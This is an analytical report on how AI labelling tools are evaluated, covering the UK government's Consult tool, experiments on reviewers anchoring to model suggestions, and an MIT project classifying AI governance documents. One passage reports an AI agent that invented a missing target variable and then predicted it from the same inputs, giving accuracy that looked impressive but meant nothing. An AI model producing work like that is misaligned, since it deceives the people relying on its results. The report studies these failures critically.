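The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult, a second UK government tool that sorts consultation responses into themes. It published evaluations of Consult on three live exercises in 2025. Reviewers started from Consult's answers, and the incubator counted how often they left them unchanged. Its main finding is that Consult's answers match reviewers' answers more closely than reviewers' answers match each other. This would be impressive if the reviewers had worked blind, but a tool can achieve it without being especially accurate when reviewers start from its answers.

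### A screen with the boxes already ticked

DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from May 2025, describes how the tool worked then. OpenAI's GPT-4o drew up themes from batches of responses, merged the duplicates and reworded the rest in neutral terms. Policy officials could revise this list, and the model then assigned each response any number of themes from the final version.

A reviewer sees one response at a time beside the list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked. She changes any ticks she disagrees with and saves the result. If she saves without changing anything, the response counts as unchanged, whether she agreed with Consult's choices, merely found them defensible or was in a hurry.

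Like the transport department, the incubator averages F1 scores over the responses, with the reviewer's final ticks as the reference labels. If Consult ticks themes A and B and the reviewer adds C, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. That response no longer counts as unchanged but still gets a high F1 score, so the F1 scores are higher than the shares of unchanged responses.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first live evaluation of Consult, on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers divided the responses between them and left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The mean F1 score was 0.76.

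The second covered a call for evidence by the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. Two groups of experts checked Consult's work. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, its F1 score was 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

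The reviewers in this evaluation must have seen the tool's suggestions, because the incubator's *Insights* page reports that they "made no changes to Consult's theme suggestions" for 64% to 69% of responses. The Independent Water Commission (2025) does not make this clear, as it describes the evaluation as a comparison of the tool's outputs with those of human reviewers, which could also describe reviewers working blind.

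The third evaluation was much larger. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits. In total, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to 17 questions. In the first phase, two people separately reviewed each of 17,000 responses, both starting from Consult's ticks. In the second, one person reviewed each of the remaining 70,738.

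| | Scottish Government | Water Commission | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses left unchanged | 60% | 64% and 69% | 73% |
| F1 score, Consult and reviewer | 0.76 | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.816 |
| Identical themes, two reviewers | not measured | 55% | 65% |
| F1 score, two reviewers | not measured | 0.74 | 0.710 |
| Median time per response | 23 seconds | not given | 19 seconds |

### Why a shared starting answer favours the tool

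Consult scores higher than the human baseline in both evaluations that include one. The Incubator for AI concludes that the tool's mapping is at least as good as a human process. It acknowledges that a reviewer's label may be wrong, so it added the double review to get a human baseline. But when reviewers share a starting answer, their baseline is lower relative to the tool's score than it first appears.

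None of the evaluations includes the following calculation, although it needs only their published percentages. Suppose each of two reviewers leaves a share u of the responses unchanged, and each decides independently of the other. Consult then matches each reviewer at rate u. The reviewers match each other whenever both leave the response alone, which happens at rate u². Both make a change at rate (1 − u)², and then they match only if they make exactly the same change. If only one of them makes a change, they can't match. So

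match between reviewers ≤ u² + (1 − u)²

Subtracting u from the right-hand side gives (2u − 1)(u − 1), which is negative when u is between 0.5 and 1. In that range, the tool matches the reviewers more often than they match each other.

With the Work and Pensions figure of 0.73, the ceiling is 0.53 + 0.07, or about 0.61 after rounding. The formula doesn't include Consult's accuracy. If the incubator had pre-ticked the boxes with a junior official's choices, those choices would also have "beaten" the reviewers, as long as the reviewers independently left more than half of them unchanged.

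When two reviewers make different edits to the same Consult output, their F1 scores usually show more disagreement with each other than with the original. In the Work and Pensions study, Consult's score against a reviewer is 0.184 short of perfect, and the two reviewers' score against each other is 0.290 short, about 1.6 times as much. If their edits never overlapped, the ratio would be roughly two.

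The two reviewers gave identical themes for 65% of responses, which is above the ceiling of 61%. One likely reason is that their edits were correlated. Some responses are clear and short enough that both reviewers leave Consult's themes alone, and others are muddled enough that both change the themes.

The theme lists could also explain the excess. The 73% comes from the second phase, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between the phases. The evaluation's tables don't give the unchanged share for the first phase. If it was 77%, the ceiling would be 65% even if reviewers edited independently, though they would reach it only if two reviewers who both changed a response always made the same change.

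In the Water Commission's figures, Consult matched at least one group on about 83% of responses. If the 64% and 69% are the shares that the two groups left unchanged, then both groups left the same 50% of responses unchanged (64 + 69 − 83). The groups matched each other on 55%, so the other five percentage points must be responses that both changed in the same way.

| What the two groups did | Share of responses |
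|---|---|
| Both left Consult's themes unchanged | 50% |
| Only one group changed them | 33% |
| Both made the same change | 5% |
| Both made changes, but different ones | 12% |

If the two groups had edited independently, both would have left about 44% of the responses unchanged, so their edits were correlated. The same was probably true in the Work and Pensions study. Even so, about half of the responses that one group changed were left alone by the other. In each of these cases, either the group that left the response alone missed an error, or the other group changed a defensible answer. When both groups changed a response, they made the same change only about three times in ten.

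The UK government's press release compares the 83% with the 55%. This comparison would be unfair even without the shared starting answer, because Consult could match either human group, while each human group could match only the other. Counted the same way as Consult, one human group matched either Consult or the other human group on 69% of responses, and the second group did so on 74%.

None of this proves that Consult is worse than a reviewer. If its answers fell between those of two reviewers with different habits, it would agree with each of them more than they agree with each other, even under blind review. The published scores can't distinguish this possibility from the effect of reviewers seeing Consult's answers on screen.

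### Two less favourable comparisons

The annex to the Work and Pensions evaluation contains a result that the executive summary leaves out. Consult also processed answers to three questions from a third-party campaign, and two people reviewed 1,000 responses to each question. Consult's F1 score was about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, and the reviewers' score against each other was about 0.48. The Incubator for AI notes that some of the confidence intervals overlap.

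These scores count in the incubator's favour in one respect, because they show that reviewers were willing to overrule the tool on a large scale. The tool's lead disappeared here, which fits the formula, because the shared starting point no longer guarantees a lead once reviewers change more than half of the answers.

In the next phase, a single person reviewed each of 500 responses per question, and Consult's score rose to about 0.86. The incubator calls this a marked improvement and concludes that the tool matches or may surpass the typical agreement between people. But with only one reviewer per response, that phase did not measure agreement between people. If clearer themes made the task easier for Consult, they would have made it easier for two humans as well, and the earlier human score of 0.48 would no longer be a fair comparison.

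The study's main comparison has the same weakness, since 0.816 comes from the second phase and 0.710 from the first. The campaign scores show how much a result can change between phases.

An older test was closer to blind review. According to DSIT, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the answers that counted as correct. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. The two advisers agreed with each other 62% of the time.

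The record doesn't show whether the advisers saw Consult's answers. They sometimes skipped a response or put a label in the wrong place, which suggests they were filling in a blank form. If so, this test is the closest DSIT has published to a blind score of Consult's mapping, and the tool came last. The gap between Consult and the advisers may be overstated, because the senior adviser could have seen the two advisers' labels before deciding. The test was also small and predates the live evaluations.

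### The same measure in engineering compliance

The share of answers that reviewers change is often called the override rate, and the unchanged share is 100% minus that rate. A pilot in engineering compliance reported its unchanged share as 88% agreement, based on a 12% override rate. By the formula above, two reviewers who each independently overrode 12% of the same set of answers would match each other at most 79% of the time, so the model would again seem to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other.

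An override rate also depends on both how often the model is wrong and how often reviewers notice. If reviewers change only wrong answers, a 12% override rate could mean that the model is wrong on 12% of answers and they catch every error, or that it is wrong on 24% and they catch half. For a compliance check, the difference between those two error rates matters far more than the 88% of answers left unchanged.

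### What the reviewers changed

The edits are more informative than the agreement scores. In Scotland, reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. In the second phase of the Work and Pensions study, they added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times, a ratio of almost three to one.

The Incubator for AI interprets this as a difference in style, with reviewers more inclined than Consult to include a theme. Consult may also be missing themes. Either way, an analyst who relied on the unreviewed output would get counts that are too low by the reviewers' standard. The transport department's tool, by contrast, tended to assign too many themes in its blind test.

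Consult probably misses more themes than reviewers added, because assisted review does little to catch omissions. In Scotland, the responses that took 20 to 30 seconds to review averaged 48 words, which take about 12 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. That leaves 8 to 18 seconds to check a list of 10 to 18 themes for anything missing.

Makinson and colleagues reply that reviewers did slow down when they needed to. Responses reviewed in under five seconds averaged 12 words and 0.07 changes, while those that took over a minute averaged 138 words and 1.10 changes. The pattern is weaker in the Work and Pensions study, where the fastest group averaged 0.40 changes and the slowest 0.72. Making changes also takes time, so the pattern is only partial evidence of careful reading.

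In Scotland, Consult failed most clearly on points that were not on the list of themes. Both Consult and the reviewers could label a response "Other" if it raised such a point, or "No reason given" if it contained no clear reason. Consult used "Other" 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", so Consult had missed a reason that the response contained.

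Some of the 793 labels were the reviewers' own mistakes. The reviewers told the researchers that they had sometimes overlooked a theme on the list or used "Other" to mark a negative response. But they had also found new points that were missing from the shorter list of themes the officials had signed off. When they went back to these responses, they often concluded that Consult's original long list would have covered those points.

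The officials found this sign-off stage exhausting. They worked through several rounds of documents, at first with only three example responses per theme, and feared they had to get the list perfect because they couldn't edit it later. One reviewer said afterwards that more confidence in the first AI themes might have made the checking more logical. Makinson and colleagues recommend trying the themes on a small sample before sign-off. That would show officials what a theme captures while they can still change it.

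For the Work and Pensions study, the incubator gave only the reviewers an option for unlisted points, now called "None of the above". They used it for 4.5% of responses, which the incubator takes as reassurance that the lists missed no common theme. The rate was better than in Scotland, where reviewers added "Other" to 14% of responses. However, 4.5% is an average over 17 questions, so the rate for one question could be much higher. The option's name may also have discouraged reviewers from ticking it when a response raised both a listed point and an unlisted one.

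The incubator used the same edits to look for bias. Reviewers changed Consult's themes for 27.0% of responses from people who reported a health condition or disability and 27.6% from people who reported none. "None of the above" was almost equally common in the two groups, at 4.41% and 4.39%. Because the samples are large, these similar rates make a big difference in visible errors unlikely. The rates would not reveal a misreading of disabled people's answers that the reviewers shared with the tool.

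### When the order of themes is enough

The developers' best argument is that these differences hardly matter for policy. Ministers need to know which concerns are most common, and the difference between 280 and 300 mentions of a theme rarely changes a decision. The incubator therefore ranked the themes by frequency before and after the reviewers' edits. In the Work and Pensions study, the 140 themes it compared moved half a place on average. Only four moved more than two places, and on five of the 17 questions no theme moved.

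This is good evidence that the edits didn't change the broad picture, but weaker evidence that the picture was right, because any error the reviewers left in place affects both rankings equally. The incubator also excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of responses to a question, because small changes in their counts cause large changes in rank. That is sensible for a test of rankings, but it means the test ignores a theme raised in 4% of responses, which is nearly 170 of the roughly 4,200 responses to each question.

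The Scottish figures show how the argument can fail. Makinson and colleagues chose the second question as their illustration because it had the fewest themes, and they point out that the top three remained the same. These are the counts for those three:

| | Consult | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Theme A | 318 | 250 |
| Theme B | 277 | 329 |
| Theme C | 109 | 142 |

The top three themes are the same, but the first two have swapped places. An official who used Consult's output to report the public's main concern would have named the wrong one by the reviewers' standard. Each theme moved only one place, so the average distance of 0.4 places for this question does not show the change a minister would be most likely to notice.

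The table also suggests that a ranking is safe to use when the gaps between themes are much larger than reviewers' typical corrections. Reviewers changed the counts for A and B by 68 and 52, which was enough to reverse the gap of 41 between them but far too little to close the gap of 168 between B and C. A ranking is enough only if the decision depends on which concerns are widespread, and not on exact shares or on a point that few people raised.

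The Independent Water Commission used Consult to help identify themes in consultation responses. On one question, 361 people described a priority for the water system that the listed options didn't cover. The Commission's published summary lists the top five priorities at 19%, 16%, 11%, 10% and 9%. Nationalisation, in first place, is about 29 responses ahead of climate resilience in third, but third and fifth are only about seven responses apart. Reviewers in the Commission's evaluation changed Consult's themes on about a third of responses, so the order of the last three means very little.

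### Wider use without newer scores

The incubator has continued to use Consult since these evaluations. According to the Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping*, the pilot has supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments, and the government plans to offer the tool to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. The incubator's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* confirms the planned wider release in 2027 and adds that the team can't take on new consultations for now.

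In early September 2026, the incubator's *Site Map* still listed only four evaluations of Consult, all dated 2025 on the *Insights* page. The fourth covers DSIT's own call for evidence on digital inclusion, which received 800 responses. DSIT's policy teams considered the mapping trustworthy but still had to read every response to write their report.

A blind score would not require a much larger study. In the Work and Pensions evaluation, two people already reviewed each of 17,000 responses. The incubator could have given one reviewer in each pair boxes without the tool's answers filled in, or done this for both reviewers on a small random share of responses.

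## Experiments on reviewers who see a model's suggestions

The UK evaluations of CAT and Consult couldn't show whether reviewers accepted labels because they were accurate or because they were already on the screen. Experiments can separate the two by hiding the suggestions from some reviewers. Few such experiments use policy documents, so the evidence also comes from crowd workers reading conversations and company reports, and from doctors answering clinical questions. Suggestions often change people's answers a great deal, but whether the answers improve depends mainly on whether the model or the reviewer is right when they disagree.

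### Four policy experts and eight interviews

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to policy work. Four international policy experts analysed transcripts of eight interviews, each about an hour long, with people who shape AI policy in India. They did this with and without suggestions from a January 2024 version of GPT-4. That model is long out of date, but the experts' reactions to it may still be relevant.

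In the first stage, topic discovery, the experts listed the topics in four of the transcripts. Two worked unaided, found 14 and 21 topics, and merged these into a list of 27. The other two received GPT-4's list of 22 topics and transcripts it had already labelled. They found 14 and 12 topics, nearly all taken from the model, and merged them into a list of 12. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20.

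GPT-4's list covered 15 of those 20 topics, some of them only in a broader or narrower form. It missed academia, transportation, policy institutions, civil society advocacy, and policing and surveillance. Civil society advocacy covered about 16% of the first four transcripts, although Choi and colleagues describe the missing topics as rare. The score of 15 out of 20 is generous because two of the four people who wrote the final list had started from the model's list.

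In the second stage, each expert labelled every paragraph of two new transcripts with topics from the final list. They labelled one transcript alone and checked and corrected GPT-4's labels for the other. Each transcript went to two experts, one in each condition. The table shows how closely each expert agreed with GPT-4 and how fast they worked.

| | Kappa, unaided | Kappa, with suggestions | Words per minute, unaided | Words per minute, with suggestions |
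|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| Expert 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| Expert 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| Expert 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 251 | 208 |

Average kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.72, which removed about half of the disagreement beyond chance. GPT-4's precision was 44% when measured against the unaided experts' labels and 71% against the aided experts' labels, and its recall rose from 58% to 80%. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so its scores rose only because the experts' labels changed.

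Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ for the change in agreement, which overstates the evidence. Their test treats about 176 paragraphs per condition as independent, but only four experts labelled them. A t-test on the four experts' changes in kappa gives a p-value of about 0.09. All four experts agreed more with the model, with increases in kappa from 0.03 to 0.55.

The speed figures are even less certain. The headline increase, from 96 to 225 words per minute (133.5%), leaves out Expert 4, who was interrupted and was the only expert to work faster without suggestions. With Expert 4 included, the increase is about 64%. Expert 3 worked at 330 words per minute, which is faster than most people read, so some of the time saved probably came from skimming.

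The study also has no independent answer key. An expert who accepts a suggestion may be giving in to it, or may have recognised a topic she had overlooked. The results are good early evidence that suggestions influence experts, but they can't show that the aided labels were worse.

### Labels that the model helped to write

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a larger, preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. The workers chose from 20 labels, many of them open to interpretation, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". In each condition, five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

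One group saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers on the form. The suggestions saved no time. Unaided annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, while aided annotators took 66 to 79, although they also had to rate the suggestions. The aided groups felt more confident in their answers.

A majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested when they hadn't seen the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they had, depending on the format. All five annotators chose the suggested label in 8% of cases without seeing it and in 38% when the form highlighted it. Adding more reviewers doesn't remove this influence if they all start from the same suggestion.

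Unaided annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's labels as text applied it to 19. This difference would have affected the study's conclusions about the public, because an analyst using the second set of labels would have reported a fairly common motive for vaccination that hardly appears in the first.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had helped to produce. The same procedure raised the score of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, from 0.44 to 0.79, although neither model had improved at the task.

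A short formula shows how much accepted suggestions can raise a score. Let p be the share of judgements on which the model and a blind reviewer would agree, and a the share of the remaining judgements on which the reviewer adopts the model's answer after seeing it. If she keeps all the answers they already shared, then

assisted agreement = p + a(1 − p)

If blind agreement is 70% and the reviewer adopts 60% of the answers she would have labelled differently, assisted agreement is 88%.

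If an organisation saves the assisted labels and uses them to test its next model, the old model has an advantage because the labels contain some of its mistakes. Other models may share part of that advantage. In this study, GPT-4's labels agreed more closely with Llama's (F1 of 0.62) than either model's labels did with those of unaided people.

The unaided labels are an imperfect standard too. Schroeder and colleagues found low to medium agreement among their annotators, so some of the gap between 0.47 and 0.79 may exist because the suggestions made inconsistent human labels more consistent. They also warn that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowd workers do.

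### Anchoring, missed topics and early trust

The best way to see anchoring is to record a reviewer's answer before and after she sees the model's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 physicians answering dermatology questions in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. In 17 of those cases, the physician gave up the right answer after seeing the model's. A lack of knowledge can't easily explain these changes, since the physicians had first answered correctly on their own.

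Assisted reviewers also miss what the model's list leaves out. Automation researchers, whose work *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises, call this an error of omission and call following wrong advice an error of commission.

The topic lists from the first stage of Choi and colleagues' study suggest that this happened to the policy experts. The aided pair mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics and rarely added their own, while the unaided pair thought all five topics that GPT-4 had missed were important. But each pair had only two people, so the difference between 12 topics and 27 could partly reflect personal habits. Each expert also worked from an assigned transcript, so the interviews may have differed.

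People miss many cases even without seeing a model's suggestions. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled a large set of texts for attributes of the speaker, such as gender or being vegetarian. Their labels were usually right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but recall was often only about 0.5. These figures cover only a subset chosen for its disagreements, so recall across all the texts was probably higher. The model found some of the cases the annotators had missed, so a model's list can help a reviewer who has already made her own.

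In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers caught errors at about the same rate whether the first three answers they saw were all correct or all wrong. The experiment tested whether a run of correct answers makes reviewers careless. It had 2,784 crowd workers, split evenly between the two conditions, check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the supposed AI answers themselves so they could control which were wrong, and they compared the two groups over the seven tables that followed the first three.

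Three answers are a short run, so these workers were in a different position from a lawyer on the hundredth entry of a list. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In Beck and colleagues' own data, workers who had expressed more favourable views of AI in an earlier survey accepted more wrong answers than sceptical workers did.

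### How far expertise protects

The policy experts and the physicians show that expertise doesn't prevent anchoring. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, October 2026) gives some idea of when expertise helps. The researchers observed 20 professionals who had 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees leave a company. The dataset didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent invented a substitute for the missing record and then predicted it from the same variables it had used to invent it, so the model's impressive accuracy was no evidence that it could predict who would leave.

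Ma and colleagues asked the participants afterwards about what they had built. Those with more data-science expertise scored 51% on average, and the others 22%. Only two participants, both experts, noticed the circular reasoning. But three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts with low scores, including one who ran out of time before reviewing the final output, had left most of the work to the agent. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their results were no better than those of other participants.

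The sample is small and the task was data analysis, so the study provides little direct evidence about document review. But it suggests that an expert's knowledge protects her only if she uses it to examine the work. That is a reason to be cautious about a report that lists its reviewers' qualifications but not the time they spent or the errors they caught.

### When suggestions make people more accurate

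Some randomised trials support assisted review because people did better with a model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians difficult diagnostic cases. The clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources. With a customised version of GPT-4, they scored 85% if they saw its opinion first and 82% if they saw it second. The graders didn't know the source of each answer, so these gains can't come from an answer key that the model had influenced.

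Another trial found very little harm from wrong suggestions. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Of their 5,264 assisted diagnoses, 9.1% were correct where the unaided diagnosis had been wrong, and only 0.6% were less accurate than the unaided diagnosis. One reason is that the model was wrong in just 120 cases. In 12 of those, the pathologists replaced a correct diagnosis with the model's wrong one.

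The evidence from documents is similar, but there is much less of it. In a pilot reported in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers extracted data from clinical trial papers. Their accuracy was 85% with a model's answers and 80% without, and the average time per item fell from 114 to 83 seconds. The difference in accuracy was about 18 of the 360 items in each condition, too small to rule out chance. A randomised crossover trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found a time saving of about 23% that was not statistically significant. Accuracy was 100% with and without the model, but on only 9 and 11 items respectively.

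Anchoring and better accuracy can occur together. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers. They corrected 110 of the 171 answers that they had first got wrong and the model had got right, far more than the 17 right answers they gave up in the 48 cases where the model was wrong.

The same behaviour would have done harm with a weaker model. If the numbers were reversed, with the model right in 48 of these cases and the physician in 171, physicians who followed the model just as readily would gain about 31 correct answers and lose about 61. Anchoring is useful when the model is right in most disagreements. A department can find out whether that is true for its own documents only by testing the model against experts who haven't seen its answers.

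### Remedies and their tests

The most obvious remedy for over-reliance on AI is to ask reviewers to judge before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that earlier research found this effective, but newer medical trials are less encouraging. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between clinicians who answered first and those who saw the model's opinion first, and those who saw the model first did 8.9% better on final diagnoses and next steps. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, all the physicians answered first, yet they still abandoned about a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted.

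A better reason for reviewers to judge before seeing the model's suggestions is that their first answer gives a blind score. If they can't edit that answer later, an organisation can use it to measure the model and use their second answer to improve the result. Judging first uses up most of the time that assistance was meant to save, so it makes sense to do this on a sample. *WhoSaidIt* had its annotators judge first but didn't compare this order with any other. None of the document experiments tests whether judging first reduces anchoring.

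The model also has to analyse the case without seeing the expert's answer. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answer, which was already in the prompt. In the transcripts, the clinician's answer appeared to influence the supposedly independent analysis. Running the model separately, without the expert's answer, avoids this problem.

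Researchers can plant known errors among a model's findings to measure what share of them reviewers catch. That share depends heavily on the kind of error. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the definitions. Every worker saw suggestions, so the low rate for these errors may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as anchoring.

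Those rates help interpret the 12% override rate in the engineering pilot. If reviewers change only wrong answers and catch 82% of them, a 12% override rate means the model was wrong about 15% of the time. If they catch 31%, it was wrong about 39% of the time. An organisation that plants only typing errors would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch the model's mistakes.

It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. The three wrong answers at the start of Beck and colleagues' task did not, though workers who missed them had no reason to become suspicious. The most useful version for document review, which none of these experiments tried, would be to delete some correct findings from the model's list and count how many the reviewers put back.

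A review process could also require reviewers to quote the passage that supports each finding they accept. This would quickly expose clauses the model invented, but would be less helpful for catching clauses it misread.

The closest test is again the dermatology study, where physicians had to rate whether each source supported the model's answer before they could revise their own. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that a source supported it. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign source quality at random. The model also chose the sources, whereas a reviewer who has to find the passage herself might read more of the text. No one has tested having reviewers find the passage themselves in document work.

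Extra steps can also bias reviewers' decisions. Half of the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected an answer. They rejected fewer answers than the others, both wrong and right, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Requiring a quotation only for acceptance could have the opposite effect and lead reviewers to reject sound findings. Asking for a quotation or a short reason for either decision would keep the effort more equal.

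The remaining remedy, which has the most direct evidence from text, is to send experts only the items on which several models disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other on 93% of judgements where the models largely agreed, and on 60% where the models were divided. Disagreement between models is therefore a sign that a text is difficult, but experts also disagree more about these texts, so one expert's ruling may only add another opinion.

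Experts help more when they explain their decisions. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used disputed excerpts from tutoring sessions to improve the instructions that models follow. The models' accuracy against expert labels reached 64.9% when experts labelled the disputed excerpts and gave their reasons, compared with 57.8% with a codebook that experts had revised.

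Neither study tests whether this method reduces anchoring, and experts who settle disputes can still anchor on the models' answers if they see them. The method also misses errors that the models share. A department using it to list legal duties would also need experts to read a random sample of the undisputed clauses without seeing the models' labels.

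## Classifying a thousand AI governance documents from a small checked set

The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws, regulations and standards by the AI risks they cover. No team of experts can read a collection of this size in full, so the value of a human check depends on how they choose which documents to read. Before running the model on the whole collection, the group compared its classifications with those of human reviewers on six documents, which were too few to measure its accuracy. The project's first headline result, that the documents cover "governance failure" more than any other risk, relied on a category that the model misapplied.

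### What the model rates

The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs. According to *Introducing AGORA*, the archive held several hundred documents at its launch in July 2024. The project now uses a copy made on 23 March 2026. Most documents in that copy are American, and most of those are federal. AGORA collects documents that directly address AI and usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, so consumer or banking law may still cover a risk that rarely appears in AGORA.

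The model classifies each document using several lists of categories. The main list has 24 risks, such as loss of privacy, environmental harm and "multi-agent risks", which arise when AI systems interact with each other. Other lists cover 14 economic sectors, six stages in the life of an AI system, the actors involved, legal status and ten technical terms.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the scale the model uses to score each document from 1 to 3 on each risk. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A 3, "good coverage", requires comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph. A document that imposes one specific duty in two sentences fits neither 2 nor 3, so two careful readers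 could score it differently even if they agree on what it requires.

The scale also requires a document to address the risk itself, so a law that creates an AI oversight board scores 1 for governance failure unless it also describes how oversight might fail.

### Five models and six documents

Mylius, Slattery and colleagues published the pilot in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* on 15 October 2025. CSET reports that the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. Hung and colleagues add that the six documents came from several US jurisdictions, and that the team considered cost as well as agreement between raters.

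Both accounts report that Claude did better than four other models, but neither gives an agreement score, so readers can't tell how often Claude matched an expert or how often the experts matched each other.

The project updated the map in April 2026. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) puts the new total at over 1,000 documents. According to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, the team replaced a five-point scale with the three-point scale, which it considered more reliable, and rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident in its scoring.

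A shorter scale raises percent agreement partly because raters have fewer scores to choose from. Two raters who choose at random, with every score equally likely, match 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 33% of the time on a three-point scale, so percent agreement on the new scale isn't comparable with percent agreement on the old one. Shortening the scale may still have been sensible, since few readers need to know whether a law covers privacy at level 3 or level 4.

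### How much six documents can show

Suppose each of the six documents receives 24 ratings, one for each risk, and an expert marks each rating right or wrong. These 144 ratings provide less evidence than 144 independent ones would, because ratings of the same document tend to be right or wrong together. For example, if a bill consists mostly of amendments to other laws, the model may misidentify its subject and get many of the 24 ratings wrong.

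Statisticians call such groups clusters, and they convert clustered ratings into the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of ratings, m is the number per document, and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same document. If ρ is 0.2, a value assumed for illustration, the result is 144 / (1 + 23 × 0.2), or about 26.

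Adding reviewers adds little information if the number of documents stays the same. If six people each rated all 24 risks in all six documents, and the correlation between ratings of the same document stayed at 0.2, their 864 ratings would carry as much information as about 29 independent ones. With six documents, this effective number cannot exceed 6 / 0.2, or 30, however many ratings the team collects. Spreading the original 144 ratings over 24 documents, with six ratings each, would raise it to 72.

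If the model were right on 80% of 144 independent ratings, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be about 73% to 87%. But the effective sample is 26, and there are only six documents to estimate how much documents vary, so the interval would be about 60% to 100%.

Picking the best of several models on the same small test also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, because the top score partly reflects luck. If five models with a true accuracy of 80% made unrelated errors on a test of this effective size, the top score would be about nine points too high on average. The real excess would be smaller, since the models read the same documents and would probably make errors on some of the same passages. The winner's score would still need to be confirmed on new documents.

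Six documents are also too few to test most rare categories. Hung and colleagues analysed the project's scores for 684 US federal documents, and the model had detected multi-agent risks in only nine of them. Six documents drawn at random from that set would have about an 8% chance of including at least one of the nine. Unless the team chose its documents to cover rare risks, the pilot could hardly show whether the model misses them. Yet the project lists multi-agent risks among the least covered, a finding that depends on how many mentions the model missed.

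### The risk that seemed to top the list

In October 2025, CSET listed governance failure first among the most covered risks. An earlier version of the project's dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Domains*, also had it in the top five, but with an asterisk. The note said the model's understanding of the category was "not correct enough" to conclude that governance failure was among the most covered risks.

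This category overlaps more than any other risk on the list with the ordinary language of governance documents, which describe audits, reporting duties and oversight committees. A model that mistakes a description of governance for a discussion of governance failing can find the risk almost anywhere. According to learnbydoingwithsteven, even a broad phrase such as "risk management" could trigger the error.

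The current dashboard lists governance failure second and replaces the asterisk with a wider warning. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now cautions that the model tends to over-attribute coverage wherever governance-related language appears, and that the scores indicate broad patterns and are not precise measurements. The category also plays a part in the paper by Hung and colleagues, whose abstract includes governance among the risks that receive more attention. These are their counts for the seven risks that the most documents mention:

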